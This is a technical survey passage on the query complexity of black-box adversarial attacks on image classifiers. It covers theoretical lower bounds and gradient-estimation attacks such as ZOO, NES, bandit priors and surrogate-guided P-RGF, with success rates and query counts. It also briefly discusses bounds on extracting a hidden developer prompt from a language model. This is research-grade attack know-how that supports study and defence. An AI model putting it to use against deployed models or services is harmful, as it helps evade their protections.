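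Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls* that the two query requirements multiply when the search is confined to a ball. Their proof does not cover unrestricted searches, because their hard function decreases without limit outside the ball. An AI research system carried out almost all of the project.

The table compares the orders of growth, leaving out logarithms.

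| Function and goal | What one query returns | Queries needed | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, value within a of the minimum | A value with fresh noise, or a noisy comparison | At least d/a² | 1/a |
| Convex, value within a of the minimum | One of a pair of values with shared noise | d/a² | 1/a² |
| Convex, value within a of the minimum | An exact value | d · min(d, 1/a²) | min(d, 1/a²) |
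| Smooth nonconvex, gradient no longer than a | An exact value | d/a² | 1/a² |
| Smooth nonconvex, gradient no longer than a | A value of one random function | d/a⁴ | 1/a⁴ |

### Concentrated curvature and the value of randomness

A factor of d appears in every row of the table, yet randomised zeroth-order methods can adjust language models with over a hundred million parameters using far fewer queries than d/a² implies. The usual explanation is that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions.

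The eigenvalues of a function's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are its curvatures along d perpendicular directions. The effective rank E is the sum of these curvatures divided by the largest. E is 4 if the function has curvature 1 in four directions and 0 in the rest, or if it has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.00003 in each of 100,000 others. If all d curvatures are equal, E is d. Peng and colleagues use a version of this measure that limits only upward curvature, and only in the region where the function is below its starting value.

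To see why E can replace d, suppose a method at a point with gradient g measures the slope along a random direction z and steps downhill along z in proportion to that slope. The slope lowers the function, while curvature along z pushes it back up. A random direction mostly passes through directions with little curvature, so the average push depends on the sum of the curvatures and not on the number of dimensions. If L is the largest curvature, the best step size gives

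average fall per step ≥ ‖g‖² / (2L(E + 2)).

If the function can fall by at most Δ in total, and T = LΔ/a² measures how demanding the goal is, the method needs about 2(E + 2)T steps of two queries each. The dimension d does not appear in this count. Peng and colleagues use this result to guarantee success with order ET queries. They also prove that, when ET is at most d, no randomised method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

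Deterministic methods gain much less. A resisting oracle can hide a direction that is perpendicular to everything the method has queried so far, and the method needs about d/2 queries to exhaust the possible directions. The limit on total curvature allows about √(ET) hidden directions, so the number of queries is of order d · min(T, √(ET)), up to a logarithmic factor.

Peng and colleagues ran five methods on a constructed function with d = 100,000, E = 4 and T = 8. For these values, the informal argument gives 96 steps, or 192 queries. The proven guarantee for the version that accepts only improvements is 595, and the deterministic formula gives about 566,000, ignoring constants.

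| Method | Random directions | Queries to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point | Yes | 38 |
| Two-point, accepting only improvements | Yes | 39 |
| Three-point | Yes | 77 |
| Subspace search, which reuses directions it has found | No | 200,009 |
| Coordinate differences | No | 600,001 |

Measuring a full gradient takes 200,000 queries, with one on each side of the current point along every coordinate. Subspace search used about that many queries in total, and coordinate differences used about three times as many. The two-point method never measured a full gradient and used about 1/5,000 as many queries as subspace search.

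The randomness has to be unpredictable. Storing the list of random directions in advance makes the method deterministic, and an opponent who knows the list can build a function that defeats it. Peng and colleagues built such functions. Runs with stored directions never reached the goal, while fresh random directions succeeded in 17 to 20 of 20 runs. This weakness would matter to an attacker only if the defender could predict the attacker's random numbers.

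Whether image classifiers offer the same saving depends on their effective rank with respect to pixels. Peng and colleagues measured a language model, GPT-2, and found an effective rank below 15,000 for 124 million parameters. That figure describes the curvature of the loss as the model's weights change, which may be quite different from its curvature as an input changes. They chose GPT-2 partly because its units are smooth, whereas many image classifiers use ReLU units, which have kinks where the curvature is undefined. The theorem also applies to an unconstrained search, but an attacker must stay inside the box set by ε.

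### Query complexity as uncertainty about the boundary

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the true labels, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples or any random numbers used in training. The attacker sends label-only queries to a two-class model and then, with no further access, commits to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible input. The paper defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets some such attacker cause errors on at least half as many inputs as a white-box attacker could, for 99% of training sets.

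This definition counts queries per model, whereas a query budget counts them per image. It fits an attacker who uses the queries to train a surrogate model, a copy to attack in place of the target, but not one who sends new queries for each image.

Their main theorem treats the trained classifier as a random object, because the training examples are random. Let P be the largest share of possible classifiers on which any single rule succeeds, and κ the allowed failure probability. Then

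query complexity ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

An attacker who receives q yes/no replies can see 2^q possible patterns of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works on at most a share P of the classifiers, so together they cover at most 2^q · P, which must be at least 1 − κ. If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million, an attacker who may fail 1% of the time (κ = 0.01) needs at least 20 queries. A large bound therefore requires the decision boundary to be extremely unpredictable, which Głuch and Urbanke describe as high entropy.

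Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the closest training example, have such boundaries. Głuch and Urbanke place two classes on parallel line segments and train on 2m random points. The boundary between the segments bends depending on where nearby points fall, so an attacker who finds one bend learns almost nothing about distant ones. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker needs order m queries to do nearly as well as a white-box attacker. A straight-line classifier on the same data takes far fewer queries to attack, because two binary searches find two points on the line, and the number of queries doesn't depend on m.

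Their second case is a small network that squares its inputs and has to separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to specify, so an attack with order d² queries should be possible. They prove a lower bound of order d for a simplified model in which the classifier's errors fill a single, randomly oriented cap of the sphere. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack as this model.

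They also connect query complexity with accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's error rate and η the share of inputs on which a white-box attacker can cause an error, and suppose the classifier errs at any one point near the data with probability at most Cδ. The query complexity is then at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)). In an earlier experiment with the two spheres in 500 dimensions, a network reached an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but small perturbations could still cause errors on half the inputs. Even with C = 1, the formula guarantees only about 64 queries. The bound grows only logarithmically as δ falls, so it stays small even for very accurate models.

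Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, defined a stricter standard, under which a perfect attacker finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. They asked how many label queries it takes to certify that an input has none, and found simple classes of model for which no finite number is enough. An attacker doesn't have to rule out every permitted change, as a certifier does, and can stop at the first one that works.

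### Counting bits

When a reply can take only a limited number of values, counting does give a lower bound. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly use a theorem of this kind from coding theory. An attacker wants the signs of all n slopes and can query an oracle, an imaginary service that accepts any guess at the signs and returns the number that are wrong. This number is called the Hamming distance. Each reply is one of n + 1 values, so m replies can separate at most (n + 1)^m sign patterns, and there are 2ⁿ patterns to separate. Hence

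m ≥ n / log₂(n + 1).

For n = 268,203 this is about 14,900 queries, an eighteenth of the number needed to test every sign separately. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also prove that n queries are always enough.

No real service returns the Hamming distance, but a score can reveal it if all slopes have the same size and the loss is linear. The change in the loss is then proportional to n minus twice the number of wrong signs. This relationship motivated the SignHunter attack. The theorem's lower limit of 14,900 queries applies only to an idealised oracle, so it does not show that any real attack can succeed with that many. Real attacks might also need fewer, because an exact score gives more information than a Hamming distance when the slopes differ in size.

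Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, generalize the same reasoning to attacks on language models, where the attacker may want to recover a hidden text such as the developer's instructions. Let I be the largest number of bits that one reply can reveal about the secret, and β the allowed probability of failure. Their main result is that an attacker needs at least log₂(1/β)/I queries. As stated, this is wrong in simple cases. If the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and one reply reveals it, I is 1 and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for a failure probability of 0.001.

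A second version in the same paper is safer. For a secret with K equally likely values, it rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors in guessing to missing information:

N ≥ ((1 − β) · log₂K − 1) / I.

This correctly gives no useful bound for the coin toss. The next table applies it to recovering all 268,203 signs in the running example, with a 1% chance of failure and every sign pattern equally likely.

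| What one query returns | Most bits it can carry | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the label changed | 1 | 265,500 |
| One of 1,000 labels | 10 | 26,600 |
| The Hamming distance | 18 | 14,700 |
| One 32-bit score | 32 | 8,300 |
| 1,000 such scores | 32,000 | 9 |

The last row leaves open the possibility that nine queries are enough with full score access, but only because the formula assumes that every digit of every score carries new information about the signs. The first row assumes that each reply carries a full bit, which requires both answers to be equally likely. This is rarely true away from the decision boundary, so real label-only attacks can need many more queries than the table suggests to recover all the signs.

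### Worst cases and wrong labels

A lower bound for a class of functions shows that some function in the class requires many queries, which doesn't establish that a particular network such as Inception v3 does. The hard functions in these proofs have either hidden directions that become visible one after another or random planes with no pattern, and nothing suggests that training on photographs produces either. Photographs and the networks trained on them have a great deal of structure, and an attacker who knows something about it starts with an advantage that the worst case excludes.

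The constants also leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. Peng and colleagues give one of the few results with explicit constants, proving that deterministic methods need between dT/500 and 10dT queries on smooth functions with no limit on effective rank. With d = 268,203 and T = 8, that is between about 4,300 and 21 million queries.

The goals in these bounds also differ from the attacker's. The nonconvex bounds apply to finding a point where the gradient is almost zero, but an attacker confined to a box usually ends near a corner, where the loss would still rise outside the box, so the gradient need not be small. The convex bounds apply to getting close to the optimal value, but an attacker can stop as soon as the label is wrong.

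Suppose the attacker measures the slope along k random perpendicular directions and combines the measurements by least squares, which *Prior Convictions* identifies as the best estimate without prior knowledge. On average, these directions capture a share k/d of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient is about √(k/d). In the running example, 2,682 directions give a similarity of 0.1 and take a hundredth of the queries needed for a full gradient. On a linear loss, a step along that estimate raises the loss a tenth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, and the attack succeeds if that increase is enough to change the label.

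The bound for recovering every sign also concerns a different goal from the attacker's. Moon and colleagues' attack on Inception v3 averaged 722 queries, about a twentieth of the 14,900 that the idealised oracle would require. It could use fewer because it didn't have to find all the signs.

However, wrong labels can be hard to find. In the earlier example, where only one corner succeeds and there are no other clues, finding that corner takes exponentially many queries. Between that extreme and a linear loss, the number of queries depends on the shape of the particular network's loss, which has to be measured by experiment because the theorems don't specify it.

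## Experiments on estimating the gradient from scores

The theorems don't determine how many queries it takes to attack a real classifier, so attackers had to find out by experiment. The most direct approach is to estimate the gradient from the scores and pass the estimate to a white-box method such as PGD. Between 2017 and 2019, the number of queries these attacks needed per image on ImageNet classifiers fell from hundreds of thousands to between one and two thousand, largely because attackers learned to use much less accurate estimates.

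### One pixel value at a time

Changing each value in turn by a small step h gives a finite-difference estimate of the gradient, at a cost of 268,204 queries for Inception v3. Each estimated slope is off by about hcᵢ/2, where cᵢ is the curvature of the loss along value i. Querying on both sides of x cancels this curvature term:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + heᵢ, y) − L(x − heᵢ, y)) / 2h.

The error then shrinks with h² instead of h, but a full gradient takes 536,406 queries.

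*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses the two-sided version but never estimates a full gradient. Its attack uses coordinate descent, which changes a few values at a time. Each iteration picks 128 values, measures their slopes with 256 queries and updates those values at once. The size of each update comes from Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps running averages of every value's slope and squared slope. The attack also uses logarithms of the probabilities, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability.

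For large images, the attack also reduced the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072 by searching for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging it to 299 by 299 by interpolation. For images that were hard to attack, it moved on to grids of 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128, where it more often chose values to update from regions where the perturbation was already large.

On CIFAR-10, ZOO almost matched a white-box attack. It succeeded in every untargeted attack and 96.8% of targeted ones, with perturbations only slightly larger than the white-box attack's. But each run could take 1,000 iterations, or 256,000 queries, for an image with 3,072 values, and ZOO repeated the run up to nine times to balance perturbation size against the chance of success.

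On Inception v3, Chen and colleagues allowed 1,500 iterations per image for untargeted attacks, which is 384,000 queries and took about 20 minutes. The attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box attack needed. They tried a targeted attack on only one image, a bagel, chosen because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Getting the model to classify it as a "grand piano" took 15,227 iterations, or 3.9 million queries. Without the growing grid, the attack had still not succeeded after 20,000 iterations. Without the preference for promising regions, it needed about 2,200 more iterations than the full attack. One deliberately hard image is weak evidence of how many queries a targeted attack usually needs, but the results suggest that the growing grid mattered more than the preference for promising regions.

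### Random directions

Changing one pixel value barely changes the loss. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) instead changes all values at once along a random direction and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in the loss, as Duchi and colleagues had done for convex functions. It uses one direction per step until the attack first succeeds, then several per step to make the perturbation smaller. It also builds perturbations in a smaller space, using either interpolation or an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. Together these changes cut ZOO's average query count by at least 93% on three datasets, but it is unclear how much of that reduction came from the random directions alone.

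Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues brought to black-box attacks in 2018, arrive at a similar estimate by another route. NES tries to raise the average loss over a cloud of images x + σu, where u is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution and σ, the smoothing width, sets the size of the cloud. This average is an integral of the loss times the density of the cloud. Moving x changes only the density, and the derivative of the logarithm of a normal density is u/σ. The gradient of the average is therefore

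∇E[L(x + σu, y)] = E[u · L(x + σu, y)] / σ,

which contains no slopes, only values of the loss. An attacker can estimate it by sampling.

Sampling one point at a time works badly, however. Each sample includes the term u · L(x, y)/σ, which averages to zero but can be enormous. With a loss of 2 and σ at 0.001, it is a random vector multiplied by 2,000. NES removes this term by sampling in opposite pairs. With n pairs, the estimate is

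ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ uⱼ · [L(x + σuⱼ, y) − L(x − σuⱼ, y)].

Each pair amounts to a two-sided finite difference along a random direction, so pairing also cancels the curvature term.

Sampling in pairs takes two queries per direction. Subtracting L(x, y) from each sample also removes the large term and takes only one query per direction, plus one shared query, but it leaves the error from curvature. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) compared this one-sided version with NES on Inception v3, using a limit on Euclidean distance. The one-sided version averaged 1,309 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images, compared with 1,718 queries and 95.5% for NES. This fits the idea that sampling more directions helps more than estimating each slope slightly more accurately, although the two attacks may also have differed in other settings.

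In the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, PGD follows the sign of the NES estimate. They set σ to 0.001 and used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, per estimate. Each step uses one estimate, so their median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack corresponds to 231 steps. Moon and colleagues gave white-box PGD 200 steps for the same kind of attack, though with steps a tenth as long.

NES therefore needed about as many steps as a white-box attack, even though it estimated each gradient from 50 queries instead of 268,204. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier methods such as ZOO. The figure is rough because they did not run the two methods side by side, and because ZOO minimizes the Euclidean size of the perturbation while NES keeps its maximum norm within a fixed limit.

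### How far off the estimate is

The cosine similarity between an estimate and the true gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On average, k random directions in d dimensions capture a fraction k/d of the gradient's squared length, so the best estimate from them has a cosine similarity of about √(k/d). For k = 1,000 and d = 268,203, this is about 0.06, or an angle of 86.5 degrees.

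Averaging the samples, as NES does, works almost as well as projecting. For simple averages, Cheng and colleagues derive k/(d + k − 1) instead of k/d, and the cosine is again 0.06.

The next table applies the formula to the running example. The last column assumes that the slopes follow a normal distribution.

| Directions measured | Cosine with the true gradient | Signs right |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 50.3% |
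| 100 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 51.9% |
| 10,728 | 0.20 | 56.4% |
| 67,051 | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| 268,203 | 1.00 | 100% |

One NES estimate from 25 pairs gets hardly more signs right than tossing a coin for each pixel value.

### Why a poor estimate can be enough

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with a single FGSM step (ε = 0.05), but used the correct sign for only a random 20% of the gradient's values. They set the other signs at random, so about 60% were correct overall. The classifier misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 images.

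The straight-line approximation explains why this works. The correct fifth of the signs contributes about a fifth of the full rise in the loss, and the random signs mostly cancel out. The attack therefore raises the loss about as much as a perfect FGSM step with ε at 0.01. Moon and colleagues found that white-box PGD fooled Inception v3 on 99.5% of images at that limit. A limit of 0.05 is far more than a well-aimed attack needs, so a black-box attack can succeed even when most of its signs are random.

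The 60% may overstate the effect somewhat, because it covers all 1,000 images and Inception v3 gets about a fifth of ImageNet images wrong without any attack. The 70% that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found with correct signs for the largest 30% of slopes doesn't have this problem, because they counted only images that their models had classified correctly.

The experiment also used much more accurate signs than NES gets in one step. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, a step along the signs of an estimated gradient raises the loss by a fraction of the full FGSM increase, and that fraction equals the cosine between the estimated and true gradients. To match the 20% experiment, NES would need a cosine of 0.2, which takes about 10,700 directions.

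NES gets closer to this by accumulating measurements. Each step uses new random directions, and if the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the estimates add up. The median targeted attack measured 5,775 directions over 231 steps. If the gradient had stayed the same throughout, the combined estimate would have had a cosine of about 0.15. Untargeted attacks can succeed with a lower cosine. NES was the older attack in the earlier comparison from *Prior Convictions*, where it averaged 1,735 queries. Even if every query had measured a new direction, the combined cosine would have been 0.08. The 1,735 average excludes the 22.2% of images on which NES failed, which presumably needed a better estimate.

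### Many rough steps or a few careful ones

An attacker with a fixed budget has to choose between more steps and better estimates. Lin, Song and Xu (2025), in *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, worked out this trade-off for smooth functions without constraints. If each step averages the results from q directions, as NES does, and uses the best step size, its guaranteed progress is proportional to

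q / (q + d + 1).

Dividing by q gives the progress per direction, 1/(q + d + 1), which is greatest when q is 1, so one direction per step is always best with simple averaging. Projection corrects for overlaps between directions, and its guaranteed progress per step is proportional to q/d. With projection, only the total number of directions matters for general convex and nonconvex functions, but for strongly convex functions it is best to measure all d directions before each step.

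For an attack on a large image with d at 268,203, averaging over 50 directions per step instead of using 1 lowers the guaranteed progress per direction by only 0.02%. The formula predicts larger differences at 1,000 dimensions, and Lin and colleagues saw clear differences in their tests at that size. But when they fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, one direction per step again made better use of 20,000 queries than 10 or 100 did. The formula predicts almost no difference at that size, so something else must favour small steps. One possibility is that the longer steps that suit a better estimate go beyond the region where the measured slopes still hold.

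The formula also leaves out PGD's sign step, which moves every value by the same amount however poor the estimate is. With a very rough estimate, much of the perturbation limit is therefore used up on noise. Attackers have chosen the number of samples per step by trial and error. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tuned NES by grid search and chose 100 samples per step for the maximum norm and 10 for Euclidean distance.

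### Where the estimates go wrong

Every finite difference needs a step size. If the step is too large, the loss curves along the way and the measured slope is wrong. If it is too small, rounding hides the change in the loss. Suppose a pixel value has a slope of 0.01 and the attacker uses ZOO's step of 0.0001. The loss changes by one millionth, which is too small to show up in scores rounded to four decimal places. Rounding is less of a problem with random directions, because moving all 268,203 values by a given amount, each up or down at random, typically changes the loss about 518 times as much as moving one value by that amount.

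Rounding the input can also erase the small changes used to estimate the gradient. Brightness in an ordinary image file changes in increments of 1/255, or about 0.004. ZOO's step is about a fortieth of that, so saving the altered image in such a file would erase the change. With NES at σ = 0.001, starting from an unaltered image, rounding would erase the change to about 95% of the values. Attacks that work on a model on the researcher's own computer may therefore need much larger steps against a service that accepts only image files.

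Defences can also distort the estimates through gradient masking or added randomness. Randomness is especially damaging because the attacker divides the difference between two scores by a very small number. If random variation shifts each score by about 0.01 and σ is 0.001, the measured slope is typically off by about 7, however small the true slope is.

Cheng and colleagues ran both kinds of estimate against defended versions of Inception v3, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image.

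| Defence | NES success rate | One-sided version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Random changes to the input | 23.2% | 19.5% |

The low success rates are due more to weak attacks than to the safety of the defended models. In the same experiments, an attack that added prior knowledge to the one-sided estimate succeeded on 82.3% of images against the randomised defence.

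Tuning also affects published query counts. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran NES and two related attacks with their published settings, all three did worse than expected. The researchers suspected that differences in software, models or input scaling were the cause, and retuned the attacks on an artificial function before comparing them. So part of the gap between two attacks in a paper can come from how carefully each one was tuned.

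### The best estimate for an attacker who knows nothing

Better tuning can't overcome the √(k/d) limit. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues ask whether any other way of combining the same measurements could. They define the goal as finding the unit vector ĝ that maximizes the expected inner product with the true gradient g.

Measuring slopes along k directions gives k linear equations, Ag = y, where each row of A is a direction and y lists the measured slopes. With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit. Least squares picks the shortest:

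ĝ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y.

With the directions scaled to a length of about 1, the NES estimate is simply

ĝ = Aᵀy.

The two estimates differ only by the matrix (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlaps between directions. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this matrix is close to the identity and the estimates are nearly equal.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two estimates, but it is too loose to be useful at realistic sizes. For 100 queries and 300,000 pixel values, it allows the estimates' inner products with g to differ by 1.25 times the squared length of g, although they can never differ by more than the squared length itself. Lin and colleagues provide firmer support by showing that the overlaps shrink in proportion to √(k/d), which is about 0.02 for 100 directions. In their language-model tests, simple averaging and an approximate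 form of projection gave almost indistinguishable results.

The claim that least squares is optimal relies on two theorems. If there are as many independent measurements as unknowns, with normally distributed noise of equal size in each, least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate. An attacker usually has far fewer measurements, so no estimate can be unbiased for every possible gradient. For this case, Ilyas and colleagues cite a 1994 result that the shortest solution has the smallest variance among estimates that fit all the measurements exactly.

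Both theorems assume that nothing is known about the gradient in advance. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, k exact slopes give no information about which way it points along the remaining d − k directions, so by symmetry the best guess there is zero. Choosing each new direction based on earlier replies doesn't help, because every new perpendicular direction still captures 1/d of the gradient's squared length on average.

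An attacker who knew that most slopes were close to zero could do better with compressed sensing, a set of methods that recover such sparse signals from few measurements. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images were sparse when expressed in individual pixel values, wavelets (patterns of different sizes and positions) or principal components (the patterns along which the data vary most). They were not sparse in any of the three. But gradients can have other kinds of structure. Neighbouring pixels, for example, tend to have similar slopes, and least squares is not necessarily optimal for an attacker who uses that fact.

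## Experiments on adding prior knowledge

The proof that least squares gives the best estimate assumes that the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. Real gradients are more predictable than that, and an attacker who knows something about them in advance can beat the √(k/d) limit. To allow for this, Ilyas and colleagues change the attacker's goal to maximising

E[ĝᵀg | I],

where I stands for everything the attacker knows, including the replies so far. The best estimate ĝ is the average of all the gradients that are consistent with I, scaled to length 1. A prior can fill in components of it that the attacker hasn't measured.

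Even a weak prior can save many queries. A single known direction with cosine α to the gradient captures a fraction α² of the gradient's squared length, as much as α²d random directions do on average. In the running example, a direction with a cosine of only 0.1 captures as much as 2,682 random directions do on average.

### Gradients from one step to the next

NES discards each gradient estimate after one image step, although the next gradient is usually similar. Ilyas and colleagues compared the true gradients at successive steps of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that their cosine similarity was typically about 0.9. The gradients stayed correlated even when a single step had a Euclidean length of 4, a typical limit for the total change in a whole attack.

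An estimate with a cosine of 0.1 to the current gradient should therefore still have a cosine of about 0.09 at the next step. If the gradient kept changing at this rate, old measurements would lose 19% of their remaining value at each step (1 − 0.9²). An attacker who reused them perfectly would have about five times as much information as one who used only the latest step, and an estimate with a cosine a little over twice as high. The practical gain over NES is smaller because the altered image already reflects earlier estimates.

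### Tiles in place of pixels

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can give a whole square of pixels the same change. Ilyas and colleagues tested this similarity on 5,000 ImageNet images by replacing the gradient at each pixel with the average over its tile, separately for each colour channel. The averaged gradient kept a relatively high cosine similarity with the original, even for large tiles.

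Cheng and colleagues used a grid of 50 by 50 tiles with three colours, or 7,500 unknowns. On Inception v3, each tile covers about 6 by 6 pixels, and the number of unknowns falls by a factor of 36. The attacker pays for this by losing all detail within a tile. If A is the cosine between the averaged gradient and the true one, averaging over q random directions gives a cosine of about

√(A²q / (7,500 + q − 1)),

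compared with √(q / (268,203 + q − 1)) without tiles. The next table works this out for tiling that loses nothing and for an illustrative A of 0.5.

| Directions measured | Cosine without tiles | With tiles, no loss | With tiles, A = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 7,500 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

When A is 0.5, tiling discards three quarters of the gradient's squared length, but the attacker still does about three times as well with 50 or 1,000 directions as without tiles. Tiling neither helps nor hurts when A is about 0.17, the average for a gradient with no spatial pattern. Its drawback is that the cosine can't exceed A, however many queries the attacker makes. For an A of 0.5, an attacker without tiles would need 67,051 directions to reach that limit by least squares, far more than the usual budget of 10,000 queries.

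The measured saving was much smaller than the factor of 36. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Inception v3 with the maximum norm, tiles cut the average number of queries for the attack with one-sided estimates from 1,565 to 1,034 and raised its success rate from 94.4% to 97.2%. The step size is part of the reason the saving was small. Each step took about 51 queries and moved a pixel value by a tenth of the limit, so even with perfect estimates the attack would need about 510 queries to reach the limit.

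Tiling also reduces the number of corners from an 80,738-digit number to a 2,258-digit one, but the attack needed only a third fewer queries.

### The bandit algorithm

Ilyas and colleagues combined both priors in an attack based on bandit optimisation. In each round of a bandit problem, a player chooses an action and learns only that action's reward. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the reward is how fast the loss rises in that direction.

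1. **Latent vector.** The attacker keeps a running guess v at the gradient, which starts at zero. With tiles, v has one entry per tile and colour, and the attacker enlarges it to full size before applying it to the image.
2. **Two queries.** The attacker draws a random direction u of length about 1 and queries the loss at x + s(v + δu) and x + s(v − δu). The number s sets the size of the probe, and δ sets how far the two points lie on either side of the current guess.
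3. **Update.** The difference between the two losses shows whether v should move towards u or away from it:

 Δ = u · [L(x + s(v + δu), y) − L(x + s(v − δu), y)] / (δs).

When the limit is on Euclidean distance, the attacker updates the guess v to v + ηΔ, where η is a learning rate. When the limit is on the maximum norm, a different formula keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The attacker then moves the image a fixed distance along v, or along the signs of v for the maximum norm, and projects it back within the limit. The next round starts from the new image and the updated v.

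(The published pseudocode subtracts the losses in the opposite order, which would make the attack lower the loss.)

If the gradient never changed, the Euclidean version without tiles would add up NES's paired estimates. Because the gradient estimate v carries over from one step to the next, the attacker can update the image after every two queries, instead of every 100 as in NES.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3 with 10,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The table's averages cover only successful attacks. "Shared images" are those on which NES succeeded.

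| Limit | Attack | Average queries | Failures | Average on shared images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Maximum norm | Bandits, time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Maximum norm | Bandits, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |
| Euclidean | NES | 2,938 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Euclidean | Bandits, time prior | 2,690 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Euclidean | Bandits, both priors | 1,858 | 15.5% | 999 |

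With both priors, the attack used 1.6 times fewer queries on average for either norm. On the shared images, it used 2.5 times fewer for the maximum norm and 2.9 times fewer for Euclidean distance. It also failed 4.8 times less often for the maximum norm and 2.2 times less often for Euclidean distance. In places, the paper's text gives larger figures that its table does not support, including a fivefold saving in queries for Euclidean distance and six times fewer failures for the maximum norm.

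Tiles reduced queries by a larger percentage than the time prior did. On the shared images, the time prior cut queries by 30% for the maximum norm and 18% for Euclidean distance. Adding tiles cut the remaining queries by 42% and 59%, respectively.

The gains were less consistent on other ImageNet classifiers. Without retuning, the attack with both priors beat NES on ResNet-50 for both norms. On VGG16, it averaged 594 queries for Euclidean distance, compared with 1,244 for NES, but it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reran both attacks on VGG16. The attack with both priors averaged 278 queries and succeeded on 94.9% of images, while NES averaged 1,081 queries and succeeded on 98.7%.

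### Borrowing a gradient from another model

Two classifiers trained for the same task often have related gradients. An attacker with a surrogate model can compute the surrogate's gradient by backpropagation, without querying the target, and use it as a prior for the target's gradient. The simplest transfer attack uses only the surrogate to alter the image, and works if the altered image also fools the target. It can't correct for differences between the two gradients.

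The attack of Cheng and colleagues, called P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), combines the surrogate's gradient with queries. Let v now be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and α its cosine with the target's gradient. Each direction the attacker measures is a mixture,

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w,

where w is a fresh random unit vector perpendicular to v. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses nothing else. The attacker then combines the measured slopes by simple averaging, as in an ordinary random estimate.

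Cheng and colleagues derived the best λ for any α, d and number of directions q. It has two cut-offs:

- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)

Between them, λ rises with α. The table applies the rule to the running example with 50 directions per step.

| Cosine α of surrogate and target | Random directions worth as much | Best weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0 |
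| 0.01 | 27 | 0.013 |
| 0.015 | 60 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 107 | 1 |

A surrogate gradient whose cosine with the target's gradient is just 0.02, an angle of about 89 degrees, is already better than any estimate the attacker could get by adding 50 random measurements. The attack then uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged and saves the 50 queries.

The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it cheaply. One extra query gives the slope along v. Dividing that slope by the length of the target's gradient gives α, and the length is a single number that a few random slopes can estimate. Each squared slope averages 1/d of the squared length, so

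‖g‖ ≈ √( (d/S) · (sum of S squared slopes) ).

Cheng and colleagues used S = 10 and repeated the estimate every ten steps. With ten slopes, the estimated length is typically off by about 22%, but the whole check takes only about two queries per step.

This check protects the attacker from a misleading surrogate. If the slope along v is negative, the attacker reverses v. If α is close to zero, λ falls to zero and the attack goes back to using ordinary random directions. In the experiments, the surrogate was most useful at the start of an attack, and the average λ fell as the attack went on.

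Cheng and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 10,000 queries, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate. These are the results on Inception v3.

| Attack | Euclidean: success | Average queries | Maximum norm: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 97.7% | 1,309 | 94.4% | 1,565 |
| With surrogate, λ fixed at 0.5 | 96.5% | 1,119 | 85.4% | 1,578 |
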